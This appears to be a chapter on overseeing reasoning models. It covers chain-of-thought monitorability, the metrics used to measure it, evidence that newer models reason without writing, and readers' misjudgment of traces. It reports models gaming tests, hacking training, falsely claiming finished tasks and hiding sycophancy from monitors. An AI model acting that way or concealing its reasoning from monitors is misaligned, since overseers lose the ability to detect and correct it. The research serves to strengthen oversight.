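If two critics each miss half of the errors, together they miss 25 percent when their misses are unrelated, 35 percent when the correlation between their misses is 0.4, and 50 percent when they always miss the same errors.

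Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so their errors are probably related. Song cites a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues (2025). On one set of tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. With four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would agree only a third of the time. Shared training may not be the only reason, since a question may contain a lure that would tempt almost any reader, as 10 cents does. But larger and more accurate models had more highly correlated errors, so the best available critic may also share more of the author's mistakes.

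When two sessions of the same model looked for errors in Song's experiment, 52 percent of the errors they found were found by both. For two different models, the share was between 37 and 46 percent. Using different models therefore made the reviews somewhat more independent, but far from completely so.

Some kinds of error may escape every model. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, looked for flaws that researchers had introduced into chains of reasoning about images. All six had the most trouble noticing omissions, and so did people. Adding another model or a person might therefore do little to help catch omissions.

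A critic can also gain independence by using evidence that the author didn't have. If a reviewer runs a program and it crashes, the evidence of an error doesn't depend on either model's training, and the reviewer can demonstrate the error to the author in Laughlin and Ellis's sense. This works less well for omissions, because a test can reveal a missing feature only if the test's writer thought to check for it.

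## When a model has to write its reasoning down

The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment explained why they liked a pair of stockings after they had chosen it, so their explanations could not affect the choice. A reasoning model writes its trace before it answers, and on a long enough problem it can't reach the answer without one. This is the main difference between a trace and a human explanation, and it gives overseers a reason to read traces even though they can leave out a hint that decided the answer. But the newest models can solve much harder problems than their predecessors without writing anything down.

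### Working that the answer depends on

Suppose someone has to multiply 47 by 86 by 29. On paper, most people would write down the product of the first two numbers and then multiply it by the third:

47 × 86 = 4,042

4,042 × 29 = 117,218

If someone else changed the 4,042 to 4,052 between the two steps, the person would end up with 117,508, because the number on the paper is part of the calculation. Rewriting a shopper's explanation would not change which stockings the shopper had picked. Someone who does the calculation in their head also needs the 4,042, but an observer can't see it and has to rely on what the person reports.

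A model's layers can do only part of a long calculation for each token. Suppose a problem takes S successive steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and the layers can perform at most L of these steps per token. A rough minimum follows from the account that Korbak and colleagues give of how information moves through a model:

intermediate results the model must write ≥ S/L, rounded up, minus 1

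Suppose a task takes 100 steps and the model can do 30 steps per token (both figures are invented). S/L is then about 3.3, which rounds up to 4, so the model must write down an intermediate result at least three times.

Only steps that must happen one after another count toward whether a model has to write its reasoning down. Adding eight numbers one at a time takes seven steps, but adding them in pairs takes only three rounds, and a model's layers can do many additions at once. A calculation that takes a person a long time may therefore take a model few successive steps if it splits into independent parts.

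The argument also doesn't guarantee that people can understand what the model writes. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in theory give words its own meanings. In practice, models learn from so much human writing that they tend to use words in their traces much as people do. The trace may also be incomplete, because an influence that took almost no computation may never appear in it.

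### Necessity and habit

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to read traces. The first is necessity, meaning that a model can't do some tasks without writing. The second is propensity, meaning that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, and overseers can learn from it. For example, models that were about to exploit a flaw in their training have written "Let's hack". Traces have also helped developers find problems with their tests, such as software bugs or a model's suspicion that it is being tested.

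It is unclear how many of these successes depended on the model needing to write its reasoning down. An overseer would need to know, because a trace with no sign of a harmful act is fairly good evidence that the model isn't attempting it if the act takes long reasoning, but weak evidence if it takes little. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most severe risks require planning that the model would have to write down, but they leave the question open. As companies trust AI systems with more important work, a model may be able to do serious damage with a single command.

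In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI gave models tasks that were impossible because a tool failed or an image was missing. Some models falsely implied that they had done the task, and some of their reasoning traces gave no sign of this. In the other tests of misconduct, the researchers' monitor seemed to miss only a few cases, and most of those turned out to be mislabeled. The researchers suggest that lying about having finished a task is simple enough for a model to do without written reasoning.

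### How researchers measure monitorability

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability broadly, to cover anything a system might be doing. Guan and colleagues use a narrower definition that they can test. They define it as how accurately a monitor, usually another language model, can predict a specified property of a model's actions, such as whether they are harmful.

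Monitorability differs from faithfulness, which is whether the trace describes what produced the answer. A faithful trace in French is useless to a monitor that can't process French. A trace can also omit most of the computation behind an answer and still make it obvious that the model intends to fake a test result. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model, so a better monitor can raise it without any change to the traces.

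Guan and colleagues score it by multiplying two rates:

score = share of true cases the monitor flags × share of other cases it clears

A monitor that flags 80 percent of the cases with misconduct and clears 90 percent of the cases without it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

They chose this score because models misbehave at different rates. F1, the measure Song used to compare reviewers, falls when misconduct becomes rarer, even if the monitor is just as good at recognizing it. The new score stays the same, which makes comparisons between models fairer, but it can hide how many alarms are false when misconduct is rare. A monitor with both rates at 99 percent scores 0.98 whether half of a model's runs involve misconduct or only one in a thousand does, but the share of its alarms that are real drops from 99 percent in the first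 case to 9 percent in the second.

To calculate the score, the researchers have to know what a model really did or what influenced it. They use three kinds of test:

- In an intervention test, they change the model's input and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer. This extends the hint test to more natural cases. In one, the model has to diagnose a patient, and the change adds the patient's own opinion of what is wrong.
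- In a process test, the model solves a mathematics or physics problem for which experts have listed every known route to the answer. One asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, and has three routes. If the model gets the right answer, the monitor should find one of those routes in the trace.
- In an outcome test, the result itself gives the model away. For instance, if a programming task is impossible and the program still passes its tests, the model must have interfered with the tests.

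The intervention tests also deal with an objection to earlier hint tests, that some models would have chosen the hinted option by chance. Suppose a model picks that option 25 percent of the time without the hint and 85 percent with it. The hint accounts for at least 60 of the 85 percentage points:

0.60 / 0.85 = 71%

Guan and colleagues give a monitor full marks for detection if it attributes at least 71 percent of these answers to the hint. The requirement is lenient because the true share may be higher. If the model followed the hint 80 percent of the time and guessed the rest of the time, the hint would have produced 94 percent of the answers.

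*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a language model to rate traces directly for legibility (whether a reader can follow them) and coverage (whether they contain the reasoning needed to reach the answer). This takes less work than methods that need a separate experiment for each kind of misconduct, but the ratings depend on how complete a trace looks, so a well-written rationalization could score highly.

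### Longer reasoning and follow-up questions

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarized results from 24 test environments. Most of the leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor. In almost every environment, a monitor that read only the trace did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final answer. Monitors that saw all three generally did best. The weakest results came from a test of sycophancy, in which models judged who was in the wrong in real personal disputes. The traces in that test seldom revealed that the model was siding with its user.

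On the tests that didn't require tools, OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-5 scored best relative to the length of their traces, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored worst. But the monitor was also GPT-5, which may be better at interpreting traces from OpenAI's models.

The same model became easier to monitor when OpenAI deliberately had it reason for longer on the same tests. The hint tests by Chen, Benton and colleagues seem to conflict with this, because the traces that omitted the hint were longer than the ones that disclosed it. OpenAI's result is better evidence that longer reasoning helps, because Chen, Benton and colleagues compared traces that happened to differ in length, and a model may write more when it finds a question hard.

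OpenAI trained models of different sizes and found that developers could replace a large model reasoning briefly with a small one reasoning at length, which would perform nearly as well and be easier to monitor. The small model needs more computation for each answer and is slightly less capable, a tradeoff the researchers call a "monitorability tax." They trained each model only once, so some differences between sizes may be due to chance.

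Monitors also did better when researchers asked the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way. The model could still see its original trace, and it wrote a new one before replying. The questions helped most when the first trace was short, and asking repeatedly helped more than asking once. Most of the benefit came from the new trace, since monitors improved less when they saw only the model's reply. This fits the earlier finding that models acknowledge hints far more often in their traces than in their final answers. Follow-up questions also add little computation, because an overseer can ask them only in suspicious cases.

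The results on reinforcement learning were reassuring at the time. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, monitorability rose at first and then hardly changed. OpenAI warned that two runs were little evidence and that the effect might differ in much larger ones.

### Less informative traces in 2026

Nine months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reported that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a longer account of the model's safety tests, attributes most of the decline to shorter and less informative traces. At the medium reasoning setting, Astra wrote far less than Sol, more of its traces were very short or empty, and it scored lower on monitorability in almost all the test environments. Astra seems to need written reasoning less and to be less inclined to produce it, so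 both of Korbak and colleagues' grounds have weakened.

When Astra did write long traces, most of the difference disappeared. In a few environments, including the one with the patient's opinion, its traces were still less informative than Sol's of the same length. Its final answers there improved, however, because they more often mentioned the patient's opinion when it had influenced them. A monitor that saw only actions and answers did better with Astra than with Sol overall, though OpenAI traced some of this advantage to the monitor's mistakes about Sol. A monitor that saw everything generally did worse with Astra.

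A model can be harder to monitor without behaving worse. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol. This comparison is harder to interpret if the flags depend partly on traces, because a shorter trace gives a monitor less to flag. OpenAI also found that Astra did not seem able to hide reasoning that a task required. This gives some support to the necessity argument, but the argument now applies to fewer tasks.

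AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated". One of AISI's measures is how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working, with difficulty expressed as the estimated time a student strong at competition mathematics would need. Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The best result among the models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

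This is a large change, but the minutes measure how hard a problem is for a student, not how many successive steps it takes. A student may spend most of the 40 minutes looking for an idea that a model recognizes immediately, or working through calculations that the model's layers can do in parallel. The result also comes from mathematics, and planning a long project may depend more on written notes.

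OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines the causes of the trend indirectly, by measuring how well a model reasons without a trace and how much it can control what the trace contains. Control matters because training pressure on traces, or instructions about their content, can make them less informative. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control.

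Reasoning without a trace improves when the base model has lower perplexity. A base model is a language model after the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts. If p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that always gives the actual next token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. Developers have always tried to lower perplexity because doing so makes models more capable in general, so they can't easily avoid this cause of the trend. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent, though it calls both measures imperfect. A model that doesn't need a trace may still write an informative one.

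In the blog post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that the two are correlated and asks all leading developers to publish their own figures. Models with lower perplexity also tend to be newer and to differ in other ways, so even a strong correlation can't show how much perplexity contributes by itself.

Some changes to a model's design have the same effect. The post mentions press reports that Astra is a looped transformer, a design that runs information through the same layers more than once before producing a token. Each loop allows more successive steps per token. In the invented example above, doubling L from 30 to 60 would reduce the minimum number of written results from three to one.

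### Skilled people and silent models

Something similar happens to people as they become skilled. Able people do better on problems with lures mainly because their first answers are more often right. Practice has probably turned their slow methods into intuitions. A child learning to multiply needs paper for sums an accountant does at a glance. Once practice has made a step automatic, people can't report it when they think aloud, so an observer may learn more from a beginner's working than from an expert's.

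Astra's short traces fit this pattern, but the causes differ. People become fluent at the kinds of problem they practice, and the bat-and-ball training did not help with other puzzles. Lower perplexity seems to improve a model's unwritten reasoning across a much wider range of problems. Developers can also add layers or loops to a model, while practice does little to enlarge a person's working memory.

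A model's unwritten reasoning is also not necessarily intuition. A person who answers in three seconds while remembering a pattern of dots has little chance to work through a series of steps, but a model that solves a 40-minute problem without a written trace may still work through many steps inside its layers, where a reader can't see them. The human experiments used short puzzles and don't show that anyone can turn that much reasoning into a single quick answer.

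### Rewarding informative traces

Reinforcement learning normally rewards a model for its answer, so the trace needs to help the model and not the overseer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* proposes a further stage of training that rewards a trace for how much it reveals about the output that follows. The model writes several traces for the same prompt, each with its own output. The training program then compares how probable an output is after its own trace with how probable it is on average after all the traces:

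reward = [ln(probability after its own trace) − ln(average probability)] / tokens in the output

Suppose a model writes four traces on a multiple-choice question, and one of them leads to the one-token output "C". If C has a probability of 0.9 after that trace and 0.1 after each of the other three, the average is 0.3 and the reward is ln(0.9/0.3) ≈ 1.1. If C has a probability of 0.9 after all four, the reward is zero, because a reader could have predicted the output just as well from the prompt alone.

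This training doesn't use a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular one. The researchers capped the reward for traces that were already informative, which concentrates the training on the least informative ones. They also penalized the model for changing which output it gives after a given trace, to discourage it from developing a private code.

The researchers first tested the method on gpt-oss-120b after training the model to write shorter traces, as developers do to save money. A language model rated the traces for legibility and coverage, and the researchers combined the two ratings into a score from 0 to 4. The table shows the average scores before shortening, after shortening, and after the new training.

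| Test questions | Original score | After shortening | Loss recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56% | 80% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42% | 82% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 3.87 | 3.63 | 24% | 73% |

The traces became more informative while staying much shorter than the originals. But shortening had lowered scores by at most 0.31 points on a four-point scale, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether severe damage can be repaired.

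A second experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that the researchers had trained to write traces that seldom revealed when its programs passed the visible tests without really working. A monitor that read the traces caught 1.4 percent of these programs before the new training and 37.4 percent afterwards, while its false alarm rate rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 percent. Rewarding only the length of the traces raised detection to 3.9 percent, so longer traces explain little of the gain.

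Without the penalty against a private code, the monitor caught 54.5 percent but raised false alarms on 20.1 percent of the other programs. Guan and colleagues' score would be higher for that version, at 0.44 compared with 0.36. An overseer who has to investigate every alarm might still prefer the version with the penalty, especially since the model wrote far fewer working programs without it.

The training also helped models with undamaged traces. Monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses, and the models' answers came to depend more on what they had written. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes two ways a trace can become more informative. It can expose what the model was going to do anyway, or the model can change both its reasoning and its behavior. Either would help an overseer. But such training mainly affects a model's tendency to write its reasoning down, and it can't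 make a trace necessary for a problem the model can solve without one.

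## How readers judge the reasoning they are shown

A trace helps an overseer only if the overseer can interpret it. People and language models tend to trust reasoning more when it looks careful. They notice many of the flaws in an argument, but they can hardly tell from a trace which parts influenced the rest.

### The preference for visible deliberation

*Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* (De Neys and Raoelison, 2025) reports 13 studies of how people and language models rate fast and slow reasoners. In the first, 239 people read short descriptions of someone solving complex reasoning problems. The person either followed their intuition and spent little time or effort, or reflected deeply and spent a lot of both. The descriptions gave the person's accuracy as very high or very low, or left it out. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how good the person was at reasoning,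 how smart they were, and how far they would follow the person's advice.

They rated the deliberate reasoner higher in all three cases. The difference was largest when the description didn't mention accuracy, perhaps because people assumed that more thought produces more right answers. That assumption could have affected the other ratings, since people might take "very high" to mean 99 percent for the deliberate reasoner and 90 for the intuitive one. A later study therefore gave both reasoners the same exact score, either 95 or 5 percent, and people still preferred the deliberate one. The preference also appeared in samples from France and India, and when the description said that the intuitive reasoner did not need much time. Across the first seven studies, the preference ranged from 0.26 to 1.69 standard deviations, depending on the study and the stated accuracy.

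In the second study, participants could also win £1 by betting on which of the people described would solve a new problem. Seventy-seven percent bet on the accurate deliberate reasoner and 22 percent on the accurate intuitive one. But the descriptions gave accuracy only in words, so some participants may have bet on the deliberate reasoner because they imagined that person had scored higher.

People still preferred the deliberate reasoner after thinking longer. In the strictest study, they first gave a rating within 5.5 seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses, then gave a second rating without either constraint. When they knew nothing about the reasoners' accuracy, they rated the deliberate reasoner 1.9 points higher the first time and 2.8 points higher the second.

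De Neys and Raoelison also gave the descriptions to ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4. Both models preferred the deliberate reasoner, and their average ratings differed from people's by only about half a point. The two models are old, but the result suggests that using a language model as a monitor may not avoid the bias. No one in these studies saw any actual reasoning, so the studies measure what people expect of deliberation, not how they respond to a trace.

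### Longer explanations and greater confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had people read explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. In the experiments on length, some explanations gave only the model's confidence, in about nine words. Others added a short or long reason, which for GPT-3.5 typically meant 34 or 115 words. The researchers varied the explanation but not the answer, so a longer explanation was no sign of a better answer.

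People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word statements, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better, with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78. People's judgments improved when the wording of an explanation matched those probabilities, for instance when it included "I am not sure" for an answer to which the model assigned a low probability.

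These models wrote their explanations after choosing an answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested real traces from DeepSeek-R1. They gave high-school graduates eight problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with R1's answers, half of which were wrong. Each of five groups of 25 saw different material with the answers.

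| Material shown | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, seeing the trace made readers accept more of the right answers but not more of the wrong ones. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are right. The one-sided argument did raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Readers rejected wrong answers most often when they saw arguments for and against, which may work like the advice to consider the opposite. But each group judged only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers, so many of these differences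 could be due to chance.

Participants also said that 83 percent of the one-sided arguments and 57 percent of the traces had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the arguments afterwards, so they could not be a record of how R1 reached its answers.

Traces affect weak and strong model judges differently. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had models judge answers to factual questions, of which only 23 percent were right. Qwen3-8B accepted 58 percent of the answers without the trace and 88 percent with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became stricter with the trace, accepting 19 percent instead of 43. It made fewer errors overall but rejected more right answers. When the traces came from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, even the strong judges accepted more wrong answers. A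 trace can also mislead without being manipulative. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that when models judge answers about images, ordinary plausible explanations shift their verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion.

### What critical readers notice

Evidence also suggests that people read other people's reasoning critically. In Trouche and colleagues' experiments, people often rejected their own bad arguments when they believed someone else had written them. An overseer reading a model's trace is in a similar position, with no argument of their own to defend.

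*Critical or Compliant?* tested how well 800 people noticed errors in an AI's reasoning. Each read one chain of reasoning about a moral situation, with a picture, and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. They reported an error in 69 percent of the chains with a contradiction, 66 percent of those with an invented fact and 39 percent of those that left out an important step. They also reported an error in 16 percent of the chains that had none, so they were clearly not guessing, although they missed many errors.

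Readers who agreed with the AI's verdict were less likely to report an error. Agreement may have made them less critical, as Trouche and colleagues would expect, or noticing an error may have made them disagree. A confident tone also made readers less likely to report errors. The cause is clearer in this case because the researchers assigned the tone at random.

### Three checks on one trace

Suppose a company uses a model to approve expense claims, and the chief executive submits a claim for a dinner. The model writes this invented trace: "The limit for dinners is €50 a person. This dinner cost €42 a person, which is under the limit, so I'll approve it." An overseer can check three things:

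- **Whether the argument is valid.** If the limit is the only condition, the approval follows from the two figures, because 42 is less than 50. The overseer can check this from the trace alone.
- **Whether the answer is right.** This depends on the receipt and the company's rules. If the receipt shows €62, the argument is still valid, but it starts from a false figure and the company shouldn't pay.
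- **Whether the argument produced the answer.** The model may have approved the claim because it came from the chief executive, and then written a reason that happened to be sound. The trace would read exactly the same.

Critical reading helps mainly with the first check, and with the second if the reader knows the facts. A critical reader looks for false premises and for conclusions that don't follow. If the dinner did cost €42 a person, the expense trace has no false premise and its conclusion follows, so even an excellent critical reader would accept it. The chief executive's influence would show only in another case, for example if the model found a reason to approve a dinner at €62.

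### Whether readers can tell which steps mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested a simple form of the third check by asking whether readers can tell which sentence in a trace influenced a later one. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B first solved 15 school mathematics problems. The researchers then deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the later sentence again. They turned off the randomness in the model's choice of words, so only the deletion could change the result. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it.

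Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each. Each question showed a sentence from a model's reasoning trace and four earlier sentences, only one of which had influenced it. As a hint, people also saw how the model would have continued without the influential sentence. They picked the influential sentence 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance, and nobody scored above 48 percent. Spending longer on a question didn't help. On half of the questions, most people agreed on an answer, but that answer was right only 40 percent of the time.

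Accuracy was 38 percent for DeepSeek-R1's traces and 21 percent for Qwen's. A score below chance suggests that people were following plausible but false clues. In one trace about the price of 16 drinking glasses, DeepSeek-R1 worked out a total of $64 and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" This doubt depended on the first sentence of the trace, "Okay, let's see." Without that sentence, the model went straight on to state the total. Most readers instead linked the doubt to the sentence that calculated the discount.

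The test may underestimate what readers can do. Deleting a sentence that repeats a fact from the problem may change nothing, because the fact is still in the problem. A reader who picks that sentence as important can therefore be marked wrong. The test also measured effects on the next sentence rather than the final answer, and an overseer may not need to know why a model checked a sum.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* measures effects on the final answer instead. The researchers had small Qwen3 models finish each trace 50 times from every step, and counted how often they reached the original answer:

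importance of a step = share reaching that answer after the step − share reaching it before the step

In one geometry problem, the model looked for its own mistake in two steps that read almost alike. The first had no effect, while the second uncovered a sign error and raised the share from 52 to 94 percent.

Language models that read the traces were only slightly better than chance at picking out the important steps. Training them for the task helped mainly with traces that ended in a wrong answer. In those traces, 55 to 60 percent of the few steps that the better trained models ranked highest were important, compared with 8 to 16 percent in traces that ended in a right answer. Traces with wrong answers may be easier to judge because the decisive step was often the last one, where the model simply stated an answer.

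### Altering a step and rerunning

An overseer who can run the model can test the third check directly. In the expense example, the overseer changes €42 to €62 in the trace, deletes everything after that figure and lets the model continue. Repeating this many times, and doing the same from the original figure, gives a measure of how much the figure matters:

effect = share approved with the original step − share approved with the altered step

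If the model approves 98 of 100 claims with the original figure and 6 of 100 with the altered one, the effect is 92 percentage points, and approval depends heavily on the figure in the trace. If it still approves 97 with the altered figure, the figure seems to make no difference.

Chen and colleagues used this method on ten problems, replacing a step with a faulty one and letting each model rewrite everything after it. The models often recovered, which suggests that many of the steps were unnecessary.

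An effect near zero doesn't prove that the argument was irrelevant, because the model can still use the €42 on the claim form to correct the trace. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that models often restore an idea after researchers remove it, and proposes counting only the reruns in which it never returns. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) likewise found that changing a single step revealed little about its function, because the model could recover the answer from the other steps.

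A large effect is also ambiguous, because it shows that the model will follow a changed figure, but the original figure may not have determined its answer. In the experiments on anachronisms, models whose answers a probe could predict in advance often changed those answers when researchers gave them mistaken reasoning.

The overseer can therefore change the claim as well as the trace. If the model approves a €62 dinner for the chief executive and rejects the same dinner for a junior employee, the job title affects its decision, whatever reasons appear in the trace. But the overseer has to suspect that the job title matters to think of this test.

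Rerunning a trace from each step can warn an overseer who has no specific suspicion. In another experiment in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Qwen3-1.7B judged who was in the wrong in personal disputes. Without a hint, 58 percent of its traces contained at least one step that clearly changed the likely verdict. When the prompt suggested a verdict, only 15 percent did. In most of these hinted cases the verdict was already settled, and even a sentence that mentioned the hint had no effect on it. Boppana and colleagues found that an easy question can also settle the answer early, so the overseer would still have to find out what had settled the verdict.
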